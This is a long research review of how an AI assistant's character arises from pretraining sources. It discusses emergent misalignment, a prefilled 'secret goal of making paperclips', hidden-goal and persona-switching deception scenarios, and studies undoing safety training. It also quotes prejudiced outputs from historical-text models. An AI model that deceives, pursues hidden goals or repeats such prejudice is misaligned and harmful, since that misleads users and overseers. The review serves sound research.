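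Marks and colleagues make no predictions about websites or source tags, but some follow from their account. The starting weight p(z) should depend on who speaks in text that looks like a request followed by an answer. With s standing for a source,

p(z | dialogue) = Σ_s p(s | dialogue) · p(z | s, dialogue)

A small archive of support tickets could influence the Assistant much more than a recipe site that supplies a large share of the words in the corpus.

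Sources should also matter most for traits that post-training does not test. Suppose two corpora contain equal numbers of polite answers. In corpus A, help-desk staff wrote 80% of them and tutors wrote 20%. In corpus B, the shares are reversed. Help-desk staff correct a customer's mistake 10% of the time, and tutors correct a student's 90% of the time. A developer first trains both models to be polite, and politeness fits both kinds of speaker equally well. The developer then adds a few examples in which the Assistant corrects a user. With these invented figures, an ideal Bayesian learner would correct users at the following rates.

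| Examples of correcting a user | Corpus A | Corpus B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 74% | 48 points |
| 1 | 65% | 88% | 22 points |
| 2 | 86% | 90% | 4 points |

Real training is much less efficient, so the number of examples means little. But the pattern predicts that the sources' influence will be large where post-training provides no evidence and will shrink quickly where it provides some.

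Post-training may also provide conflicting evidence about the Assistant's character. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, an analysis without experiments, notes that raters usually judge single answers for qualities such as helpfulness, rather than the character who would give them. Raters may choose the more agreeable answer in each comparison even if, over time, they would prefer someone willing to disagree with them. Raters also disagree with one another. On the persona account, this leaves a wider range of possible Assistants, so the context has more influence on which one appears.

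A source tag should affect the default only by changing these weights, because the Assistant's turn has no tag of its own.

### Testing the account on behaviour

In the original case of emergent misalignment, a model expressed desires to harm people or take over the world after Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it to answer simple coding requests with insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of person would put security flaws into code when nobody had asked for them. Someone malicious, subversive or sarcastic is more likely to do so than a competent and honest assistant, so the training gives those characters more weight. Inoculation prompting fits the same explanation, because writing insecure code on request is not a sign of malice.

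The account is suspiciously flexible here. Careless programmers write far more insecure code than malicious ones do, so if the fine-tuned model had merely become incompetent, the account's defenders could have said that it had inferred a careless programmer. A calculation with invented figures shows when malice should be the likelier inference. Suppose that one author in 1,000 is malicious and one in ten is careless, and that malicious authors insert such a flaw 90% of the time, careless ones 30%, and everyone else 2%. After one flawed answer, the probability that the author is malicious is only 1.8%, compared with 61% for careless. After five in a row, the probability of malice rises to 71%, because careless people don't fail so consistently. The observed result therefore fits the account, but Marks and colleagues explained it afterwards, and a prediction made in advance would have been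 stronger evidence.

Another possible explanation does not involve a character. A network may represent harmful or wrong output in general, and strengthening that representation may be an easier way to fit the training examples than learning a rule that applies only to code. This is hard to distinguish from a change of character by looking at behaviour, so deciding between the two explanations depends partly on evidence from inside the network.

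In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, training a model to use archaic bird names led it to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. For example, it gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. On the persona account, the training moved the Assistant to the period when people used those names. But old books contain both the bird names and outdated facts about the United States, so the model may have inferred the date of a document rather than the identity of a speaker, which would not involve a persona.

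Researchers could separate the two explanations by having the fine-tuned model continue texts without a narrator, such as a price list or a railway timetable. If the continuations also took a nineteenth-century form, the model would have changed its estimate of when text in general was written. If only the Assistant's answers changed, a change of character would be the better explanation. The Assistant's character could also leak into other text, which would complicate the result, so the test would need a comparison with a model trained only on old price lists.

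The evidence from ordinary answers is weaker. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our biology". Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that the network draws on human personas when it writes as the Assistant. A simpler explanation is that the model reproduced the style of popular science articles, which often use these phrases, without representing the speaker as human. This explanation is less convincing for another of their examples, in which a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Even this claim could come from predicting what a shopkeeper would write in that conversation, without the model having a lasting human persona.

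In the paperclip example, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, ending partway through a sentence about being careful not to reveal "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", the standard goal of a runaway AI in thought experiments and stories. Marks and colleagues find it very implausible that post-training rewarded this goal. They conclude that the network drew on its pretraining text for a secret that an AI character might plausibly have.

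Marks and colleagues are probably right about where the paperclips came from. But the prefilled opening had already established that the speaker had a secret goal, and any good predictor would complete the sentence with a familiar one. They also observe that models strongly tend to stay consistent with a prefilled opening. The example therefore shows what the network has learned about fictional AIs, but it is little evidence about the Assistant's character without such an opening. Their report that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world to make paperclips would be better evidence, but they don't say how often this happens.

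The bird-name case is the most relevant of the four to provenance. The model learned a narrow habit of wording and also began to state facts from the same period, although it was given no date. It is unclear whether the model linked the habit and the facts through a person or through a kind of document.

### How much does the character explain?

Marks and colleagues are confident that the persona account describes an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that it is complete or will still hold as post-training grows. Critics who doubt its completeness often picture the network as a "shoggoth", an alien creature wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves those goals.

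Reinforcement learning provides the best argument that this is possible. Networks that start from random parameters can learn to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human games to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a persona. Marks and colleagues also found that an assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own turns. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that assigned one task if a coin came up heads and another if it came up tails. In one version, where heads meant a task the model prefers and tails meant one it strongly avoids, the model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The tendency persisted across 50 combinations of tasks and coin sides, while the base model typically gave each outcome about half the probability.

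Hidden goals are only one possible explanation for the coin flips. Post-training may have given the Assistant's preferences more weight in everything the network writes, or taught the network to continue stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers. Post-trained models also mostly behave like base models outside a chat. Given the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat markers, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as a fragment of a computer file. A network that pursued its own goals whichever persona it was writing might show some sign of them there, although a strategic one could hide them.

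At the other extreme is the view that the network only runs the character, as an operating system runs a program. The argument for it is that pretraining has already taught the network to model people who pursue goals, and post-training consists almost entirely of dialogues whose answers a knowledgeable, decent person could have written. Adapting an existing model of such a person should therefore be easier than building a new source of goals.

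But a system can behave in ways that none of its characters intends. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to have Alice lie, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Switching to Bob would mislead the user even though neither character is dishonest. A simple mechanism for choosing characters would be enough to cause this deception, and someone who studied only the characters would miss it.

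Better pretraining sources might improve every character without changing how the network chooses between them. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* raises a similar worry that, if the network has agency of its own, post-training on approved answers may improve the mask without changing that agency.

Another objection is that the Assistant starts as a character from pretraining, but heavy reinforcement learning will turn it into something else. In one scenario Hubinger and colleagues describe, training begins with a network that predicts a helpful agent in full, then gradually strips away everything except the part that plans and optimises. The remaining part could earn high rewards without resembling anyone in the training text.

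They also cite a mathematical result by Korbak and colleagues that shows what would limit such a change. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model's output distribution moves away from that of the original model. With p₀ for the original probabilities, r for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

This has the form of a Bayesian update, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as evidence. If an answer starts out a million times less likely than its rival but earns 20 more points of reward, it ends up about 485 times more likely when the penalty weight β is 1, but still about 45 times less likely when β is 2. A weak penalty therefore lets reward override almost anything the model learned from its sources, while a strong one preserves much of it. The formula describes the end of ideal training,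 and real training usually stops earlier.

Marks and colleagues reply that post-training grew substantially during 2025 and that, in their experience, the persona account predicted assistants' behaviour no less well. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and it comes from the people who proposed the account. They add that text about existing assistants enters the next generation's pretraining data, so later models could learn in pretraining a character that reinforcement learning first produced. They expect the account to fit less well if developers train models on tasks unlike anything a person does, such as running hundreds of factories directly.

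### What would count against the persona account?

An account of the assistant's character is of little use as a guide to training data if it can explain any result. Marks and colleagues accept that behaviour very different from that of any human or fictional character would be evidence against their account. But they also allow that the network may play a character badly. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, denied it in its answer and then confirmed it again. They suggest that the network was trying and failing to combine two beliefs about the Assistant, that it is knowledgeable and that it tends to answer "no" to simple arithmetic questions. This may be correct, but a similar explanation is available for almost any odd result, so anyone testing the account has to fix the prediction beforehand.

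The example of the two corpora suggests a test. Developers could train one model on a corpus containing help-desk replies and another on the same corpus with tutors' replies in their place, then post-train both only for politeness. If the account is right, the models should differ in how often they correct users. If they did not, that would count against the account, provided that both base models could imitate the speakers they had learned from. Finding no difference after long post-training would prove little, since the account predicts that evidence from post-training will eventually outweigh the pretraining sources.

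That test could still succeed if models learned only what kind of text a site contains. To find out whether models learn about people, researchers could build two artificial forums. On both, half of the posts have old-fashioned spelling, and half of the posts that give advice are blunt. On one forum the same members have both habits, while on the other the habits are unrelated. The researchers would pretrain one model on each forum, along with identical other text in which both habits are rare. They would then fine-tune both models on answers that have old-fashioned spelling but contain no advice, and ask them for advice.

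If the models infer a speaker, the one trained on the forum where the habits go together should give blunt advice nearly every time, and the other should do so about half the time. If they infer only a source, both should give blunt advice about half the time. Equal rates would count against the persona account, as long as each base model could continue a member's posts in character.

The researchers could also give the old-fashioned and modern spellers on the second forum different source tags, leaving every post unchanged. The speakers would be the same, so the Assistant's bluntness should not change. If it did, the tags would be shaping the default persona in a way that a theory about characters doesn't explain.

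## Is the assistant's character already present before post-training?

The persona selection model implies that a base model can already write characters much like the Assistant, and that post-training mostly selects among them. Minder and colleagues point out that, on this view, the Assistant inherits its values from fragments of many speakers' personas. Prompting a base model is a poor way to check this, because the model will imitate almost anyone. Researchers have therefore looked for the Assistant's traits in the network's activations and tested whether they exist before post-training.

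### How a trait becomes a direction

A persona vector v can change a trait as well as measure it. Since the vector is the difference between a model's average activations under a prompt that promotes the trait and under one that suppresses it, whatever the two sets of answers have in common, such as their subject matter, largely cancels out. To steer the model, a researcher adds the vector to the activations h as the model writes:

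h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here μ is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer, and c sets the strength. If μ is 50 and c is 0.2, each token's activations move 10 units along v.

If adding an "evil" vector makes a model give cruel advice, and adding a random vector does not, the evil vector has a causal effect on behaviour. But the vector comes from answers to prompts that asked for the trait, so a model can have a strong evil vector and never give an evil answer by default.

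### Traits that form early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted this method to base models, which do not reliably follow instructions. They described a character in the third person ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and had the model continue a story in which Alex finds a neighbour's lost wallet. In the continuation, an evil Alex might keep the cash and return the empty wallet. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour at 17 points during OLMo-3-7B's pretraining.

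The first usable vectors appeared within 0.22% of pretraining, after roughly 12 billion tokens. The evil vector's effect had levelled off by about then, while humour barely emerged by the end. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that this is because evil is common online and simple to express, whereas humour takes more skill. The traits may form even earlier, because the method works only once the model can write coherent text. The assistant-like dialogues in midtraining cannot have produced the first vectors, which appeared long before that stage.

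Vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished assistant, even though they differed considerably from later ones. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would typically have a similarity near 0. The evil answers used to compute the vectors also changed, with cruelty for pleasure becoming more common early in training.

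Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested how each stage of post-training changed the effect of steering. Training on example answers reduced the effect of only the impolite vector. Most of the reduction for evil and sycophancy came from preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and the final reinforcement learning added little. These figures measure how much steering raises a trait above the model's normal level. Preference training therefore made the assistant harder to push towards evil, but the figures don't measure how evil it would have been by default without that training.

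The main findings held for a second model, Apertus-8B, whose earliest available checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining. But evil vectors taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished Apertus assistant, so a direction found early in pretraining doesn't always work on the finished model.

### The Assistant Axis in base models

Lu and colleagues mapped 275 roles in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and found much the same main direction of variation in all three. The roles' positions along this direction had a correlation above 0.92 between any two of the models. The default Assistant was near one end, 0.03 away on a scale from 0 to 1 set by the two most extreme roles.

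They also computed a direction from the average role to the default Assistant, which they call the Assistant Axis:

a = h̄_Assistant − h̄_roles

Steering a model along this axis changes how firmly it keeps its identity. When told to play an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. In another test, the researchers kept the activations from falling below a set level on the axis. This cut harmful answers to prompts that assign a harmful role by nearly 60%, without lowering benchmark performance.

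Lu and colleagues first ran the post-trained Gemma's answers through its base model to find out how much of this exists before post-training. The main directions were nearly identical in the two models. The base model can therefore distinguish these characters when it reads them, though this doesn't show that it would write them the same way.

Lu and colleagues then used the axis from post-trained models to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". When steered towards the Assistant, the models wrote more often as therapists and consultants, and less often as speakers with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters, and that post-training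 adds associations such as being an AI.

### Why a shared direction doesn't settle the default

Suppose a model's activations have a direction for kindness, on which a fictional villain scores −10 and a counsellor scores +10. Suppose also that the base model's speakers average 0 and the post-trained assistant scores 9. In this example, post-training moved the default persona along a direction that already existed in the base model.

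A base model needs to distinguish kind speakers from cruel ones because the difference helps it predict what they will say. Finding that distinction early in pretraining is evidence that post-training doesn't have to build the Assistant's traits from nothing, but not that the base model is more likely to write as a kind speaker when nothing in the text indicates who is speaking.

The experiments with Gemma and Llama have the same limit. Their axis came from finished assistants, so they test what the direction means in a base model, not where that model lies on it by default. A more direct test could use Olmo 3, because its data and intermediate checkpoints are public. Each checkpoint would continue a plain transcript at the Assistant's turn, with no role assigned, and researchers would measure its position on the axis. If the base model already lay near the Assistant's end, that would be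 good evidence for an inherited default.

### What post-training adds

Researchers who compare a base model with its chat version can easily mistake a concept the base model already had for a new one. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that a standard method wrongly classified some concepts in Gemma 2 2B as unique to the chat model. An improved method corrected much of this error and still identified some concepts as specific to the chat model.

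Self-recognition more clearly comes from post-training. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that the post-trained model could tell its own text from human text, while the base model could barely do so, if at all.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for a less direct sign of recognition, which doesn't require asking the model. They measured the entropy of its next-token predictions,

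H = −Σ p log p

which is low when the model is confident. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web text. The second figure is equivalent to choosing among about six equally likely tokens. Chat replies may simply be more predictable than web pages, so the researchers also had five assistants answer the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers. Each assistant was most confident when reading its own.

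The base version of Llama showed no such difference, and the effect was essentially absent from the base version of OLMo-3 32B. In OLMo, the effect appeared after training on example answers, but only for text in the Assistant's turn. Preference training extended it to text outside that turn. The effect also depended on model size and was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters.

When an assistant model identifies text as its own, it may be recognising the Assistant's style more than its own authorship. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one-sentence news summaries and asked whether it had written them. The model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for human ones, but it gave similarly high probabilities for summaries from the base model. It also gave 0.89 for summaries it had written as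 a librarian and only 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate. Across 22 personas, the further a persona's activations were from the Assistant's, the less likely the model was to claim that persona's text as its own (a correlation of −0.88). These results, from a single model, suggest that the base model can already write in something like the Assistant's style, and that post-training teaches the model to treat this style as its own.

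The Assistant also seems to remain partly present when a post-trained model plays someone else. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-3-4B-IT with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the default Assistant with four assigned personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories the model wrote. Features linked to the Assistant's traits and identity stayed active in the assigned personas but were almost entirely absent from the stories.

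Differences between the prompts may explain part of this contrast. A feature for comforting the user was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and every persona, but in those samples the user had expressed an emotion. The story prompts gave the emotion to a character, so there was no upset user to comfort. This explanation works less well for a feature representing Gemma as a language model, which was active in 11% to 68% of samples for the four personas but at most 2.2% of stories.

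If the contrast holds, the other characters in a post-trained model are partly built on the Assistant. Danilov and colleagues found support for their main conclusions in Llama-3.1-8B, but they studied only post-trained models. The same arrangement could already exist in a base model for any speaker who answers questions.

### Does a finished assistant revert to its base model?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that post-training has a weak hold because it uses so little data. They compare a model to two springs joined end to end, one for pretraining and one for alignment, which here means training towards the behaviour developers want. When further training disturbs the model, its fit to each dataset worsens in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

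|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂

D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ is the alignment data, and each Δ is the loss of fit to one of them. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger, the fit to the alignment data worsens 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The derivation assumes the model trained on all the data together, but real training happens in stages, which gives the later data more influence than its size suggests.

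In one experiment, researchers saved a model at three points during fine-tuning and collected its answers at each point. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss than training earlier versions on later answers in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The researchers interpret this as resistance to leaving the pretrained state. But the two directions used different target answers, so the earlier answers may just have been easier to predict. Some of the differences in loss were also tiny, such as 0.1719 compared with 0.1721.

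In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe answers lost their safety faster, and the decline then levelled off. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and those with more pretraining. The researchers call this a rebound to the pretrained state. A safety score can't confirm that, because training on unsafe answers would make a model less safe whatever its base model was like. Comparing the full range of the retrained model's behaviour with the base model's would be a better test. The experiment shows that a small amount of data can undo safety training, at least in small, older models.

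### From directions to training documents

If an assistant's character comes partly from pretraining, it should vary with the text the model learned from. Comparing languages is a rough test of this, since some have far more text online than others. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) computed a separate Assistant Axis for Qwen3-32B in each of 31 languages. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two English runs had a similarity of 0.969 with each other, and two Swahili runs 0.886, so random variation explains little of the difference.

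The larger a language's share of Common Crawl, the more its axis resembled the English one (a correlation of 0.77). The default Assistant also moved closer to the role-playing end in languages with less text. This fits the idea that the Assistant draws on the characters each language's pretraining text provides. But languages with little web text probably also have less post-training data, and Yoo and colleagues could not separate the two effects because they had no access to Qwen's training data. The prompts were also machine-translated without human checking, and the translations may have been worse in those languages.

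Chinese did not fit the trend. It has one of the larger shares of Common Crawl, and Qwen's Chinese developer probably used an even larger share in training, but the Chinese axis had a similarity of only 0.62 to the English one. The researchers suggest that Qwen may have learned to follow rules on political topics more strictly in Chinese, which would be an effect of training choices rather than the amount of text.

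In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) came closest to tracing a trait to documents. They found 25 features in four post-trained models that caused broad misconduct when used to steer the models. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one of these features produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. They then ranked a million Common Crawl pages from Olmo 3's training data by how strongly each page activated 23 of the features. The top pages were mostly blogs, opinion posts and fan-site descriptions of fictional characters, and villains and domination were recurring themes.

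These are kinds of page rather than named sources. Olmo 3's corpus was also only a substitute for the four models' own training data, which is not public. And a page can activate a feature without having helped to create it, as a novel about a villain would if it were published after the model was trained.

Training on the pages themselves did not reliably cause misconduct. Even after another model cleaned them up and paired them with matching questions, the highest rate of misaligned answers from a trained model was 4.6%, and nearly a third of that model's answers were incoherent. Training on new questions and answers that a model wrote from the same pages produced a rate as high as 10.4%, with far fewer incoherent answers. Questions and answers based on random pages gave 4.0% in the same trained model, so the content of the selected pages mattered too. Vetter and colleagues suggest that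 such training may attach a persona from pretraining to the Assistant's role. Testing whether the pages create that persona would require adding or removing them during pretraining, which was beyond the team's computing budget.

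## How far does the mix of sources shift personality, values and tone?

Other researchers have trained models on deliberately chosen sources. Some train a new model from scratch, so that everything it learns comes from those sources. Others train an existing model a little further, which takes far less computing but leaves most of what it had learned in place. Studies may also measure different things, such as the tone of generated text, a model's answers to questions about its traits and opinions, or its behavior in a task, and one of these can change without the others.

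### Eleven mixtures and a personality test

In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) briefly continued training copies of Llama-3-8B, a base model from Meta, on eleven mixtures of sources. One mixture consisted of court documents, another of old books from Project Gutenberg, and another of the programming sites Stack Exchange and GitHub. They sampled about 68.6 million tokens from each source, compared with the trillions in Llama's original training. They then gave every model a thousand-item Big Five personality questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5.

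| Trait | Original model | Lowest variant | Highest variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.13 | 2.77 (court documents) | 3.27 (medical papers and Wikipedia) |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 2.93 (old books and Wikipedia) | 3.46 (medical papers and Wikipedia) |
| Extraversion | 3.33 | 2.91 (two mixtures with GitHub) | 3.16 (old books; medical papers and Wikipedia) |
| Agreeableness | 3.07 | 2.86 (court documents) | 3.14 (mathematics and scientific papers) |
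| Neuroticism | 3.14 | 2.75 (old books) | 3.15 (medical papers and Wikipedia) |

All eleven variants scored lower than the original model on extraversion, by 0.17 to 0.42 points. The other traits rose in some variants and fell in others, although neuroticism rose in only one, by 0.01.

These shifts are hard to interpret because the original model showed little personality. A model that chose among five answers at random would average 3, with a standard deviation of 1.41. Llama's averages lay between 3.07 and 3.33, and its standard deviations between 1.32 and 1.44. If the questionnaire has about 200 items for each trait, every average has a standard error of about 0.1. All eleven comparisons also share one baseline, so if the original model's extraversion score was high by chance, every variant would seem to have become less extraverted.

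Wang and colleagues did not train a control model on a general mixture of text, so further training of any kind might have lowered extraversion. Their benchmark results suggest that further training had some general effect. All the variants, including those trained on scientific papers, did worse than the original model on science and mathematics in MMLU, a standard test of knowledge.

The paper goes further and claims a "causal link" between features of the training text and personality, saying that imperatives (sentences such as "Fix the syntax error") increase extraversion. Its own figures don't support this. The mathematical mixture had by far the most imperatives, 12.1% of sentences, but its extraversion score of 2.99 was below the average for the variants. The paper proposes five such links, and its published scores give the following correlations across the eleven variants.

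| Feature of the training text | Trait | Expected direction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of imperative sentences | Extraversion | Positive | −0.32 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Openness | Positive | −0.13 |
| Average sentence length | Conscientiousness | Positive | 0.34 |
| Variation in sentiment | Neuroticism | Positive | −0.32 |
| Impersonal rather than personal pronouns | Agreeableness | Negative | −0.09 |

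Three of the five correlations have the wrong sign. With only eleven variants, a correlation must exceed about 0.60 in size to be statistically significant, and none comes close. The 95% confidence interval for imperatives and extraversion runs from about −0.77 to 0.35, so a modest positive link is also possible.

Wang and colleagues explain the exceptions by bringing in other features. The mathematical and programming mixtures both contain many personal pronouns, but the model trained on mathematics scored high on agreeableness and the one trained on programming scored low. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to cooperative uses of "we" in mathematics and irritable uses of "you" on technical forums. That may be true, but with five features and only eleven models, some combination of features will fit almost any result.

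Training models on different corpora, with a control and repeated runs, could show that a corpus as a whole causes a change in a score. It can't show which feature of the corpus was responsible, because court documents and programming forums differ in many ways, such as subject, length and vocabulary. To test the effect of imperatives, researchers could prepare two versions of the same documents, one with imperatives ("Fix the error") and one without ("The error needs fixing"), and train several models on each. They would also need to measure something besides questionnaire answers.

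### Models trained only on old text

A few teams have removed modern text from pretraining altogether. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The project's model list, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, includes this twin for controlled comparisons.

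talkie's stated values differ sharply from those of a modern assistant. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, adapted twelve questions from old opinion surveys and had talkie and GPT-5.5 complete each one with a verdict and a reason. The two models took opposite sides on ten of them. talkie called spanking a child who misbehaves justifiable "because it prevents him from doing worse", and judged marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful".

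This comparison exaggerates the overall difference in values, because the researchers chose contested subjects such as abortion, contraception and same-sex relations. GPT-5.5 declined to take a position in 94 of 300 initial attempts, so the researchers forced it to choose between two answers. Modern assistants often avoid taking sides on these subjects by default, probably more because of post-training than because of web text. GPT-5.5 also differs from talkie in size and training method. Yakura and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with the modern twin, which would give a much better estimate of what the sources contribute.

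It is also unclear whose values talkie's answers reflect. Yakura and colleagues compared its verdicts with the oldest available poll results and found agreement on five of eight questions. Random guessing would match at least five 36% of the time, and Gallup ran the polls between 1936 and 1969, after talkie's text ends. People who could publish in 1900 were a small and unrepresentative group, so a model could reproduce their writing faithfully and still misrepresent the public. Volunteers who chatted with talkie also pointed out that its answers were inconsistent, supporting equality in general but not in judgements about particular groups.

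A model that has learned a prejudice may not show it in everything it writes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports on small models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a 107-million-parameter model repeated a hostile stereotype of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A 349-million-parameter model wrote in the style of a demographic study and invented contradictory statistics. Given only "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group. These are single samples, and the first prompt named the topic. They show that the models could reproduce the antisemitism in their sources, but not how often they would do so by default.

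### Which speaker the old text produces

talkie's default character is not someone living in 1930. The historian behind Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, who advised the project, asked talkie 100 times what year it was. The median answer was about 1860. On one occasion, talkie named James Buchanan as president of the United States and expected Abraham Lincoln to succeed him. Asked 70 times for its profession, age and home, it usually described a man, often in London, with an occupation such as physician, journalist or "Gentleman". These are the kinds of people who wrote and published much of the English text of the period.

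The model's training text included every decade of the nineteenth century, so when a prompt gave few clues about which period to speak from, its persona varied from one conversation to the next. Res Obscura found that requests in more modern wording produced answers in the style of the 1920s, while older wording produced answers in the style of the eighteenth century. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026) criticises the project for advertising the model as "an LM from 1930", as though a user were talking to somebody from that year.

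Post-training may have shifted this character to an earlier period. Ordinary chat data would have taught the model modern manners, so Levine and colleagues built their first question-and-answer pairs from period works with a regular structure, including cookbooks, encyclopedias, letter-writing guides and an etiquette manual from 1859. Res Obscura argues that these manuals pulled the chat persona towards "the late Victorian parlor", although the base model knows about the 1920s. Nobody seems to have asked the base model the same questions, so this remains a guess. Post-training the same base model on other genres would test it. Res Obscura suggests trial records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, whose speakers were often poor and accused of crimes.

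Modern models also influenced talkie. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, talkie answered many requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and training favoured the ones it preferred. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Levine and colleagues then fine-tuned talkie on conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. After reinforcement learning, a smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of talkie was "speaking in listicles", the numbered lists typical of web articles. A judge's preferences can therefore give a model a modern style that its pretraining text is unlikely to have taught it. The team hopes to use its own historical models as judges in future.

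Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to keep modern language out of their model's answers. The model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. For post-training, they accepted an answer only if every word came from a particular historical passage or a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". One version trained on about a thousand such answers and a few dialogues, some of which used speeches from parliamentary debates as the assistant's turns.

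The rule controls the model's vocabulary better than its character. A modern model still ranked the candidate answers for quality and usefulness, and Claude Opus wrote the instructions they were supposed to follow. Modern ideas of a good answer could therefore affect which old sentences became the assistant's responses. Luo and colleagues did not measure the model's values, and they describe it as reflecting only "one possible 1913 worldview".

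They also warn that modern social values may have leaked into the training text. Some of the leaks they found came from errors in provenance data. A library may date a journal by the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can pass a filter for text from before 1914. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to one such volume. The model talkie also has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Leaked values are harder to recognise than leaked facts, because a tolerant answer could come from a later document or from an unusually tolerant Victorian.

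### Writing from a particular viewpoint

If a model's sources gave it the outlook of their time, a model trained on old text should be the best at writing from a particular place and decade. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question describes a speaker or kind of publication. One asks how central Thomas Babington Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the expected answer is the one that Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist, would have given in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had taken the lead before Macaulay intervened, while a British colonial report of 1882 credited Macaulay.

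For open models, the researchers checked whether the model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones. They also let models write freely and had a Claude model compare the results with authentic and imitation answers, on a scale where authentic passages average 90. A separate classifier judged whether the style fitted the requested date. The table covers the questions that ask for a piece of writing, and a dash means the study reports no score.

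| Model | Authentic answer judged most probable | Free writing | Fit with the requested date |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base model | 24.9% | 12.6 | 54.4 |
| talkie, after post-training | 23.8% | 32.9 | 87.7 |
| talkie's modern twin | 13.6% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | – | 26.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | – | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 71.4 | 99.3 |

The comparison between talkie and its twin is the cleanest evidence in this area because the two base models differ mainly in their training text. Training on old sources made authentic old answers more probable, as next-token prediction would suggest. The twin did worse partly because models trained on modern text tend to prefer answers in modern wording, even when the content is wrong.

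But talkie was much worse than recent commercial models at writing from a requested viewpoint. GPT-6 Astra could usually write in a style within about four years of the target date. Training only on old text does not particularly push a model to learn what separates the 1840s from the 1890s. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong descriptions of the speaker, its score for free writing fell from 68.0 to 54.3, so it was using the descriptions.

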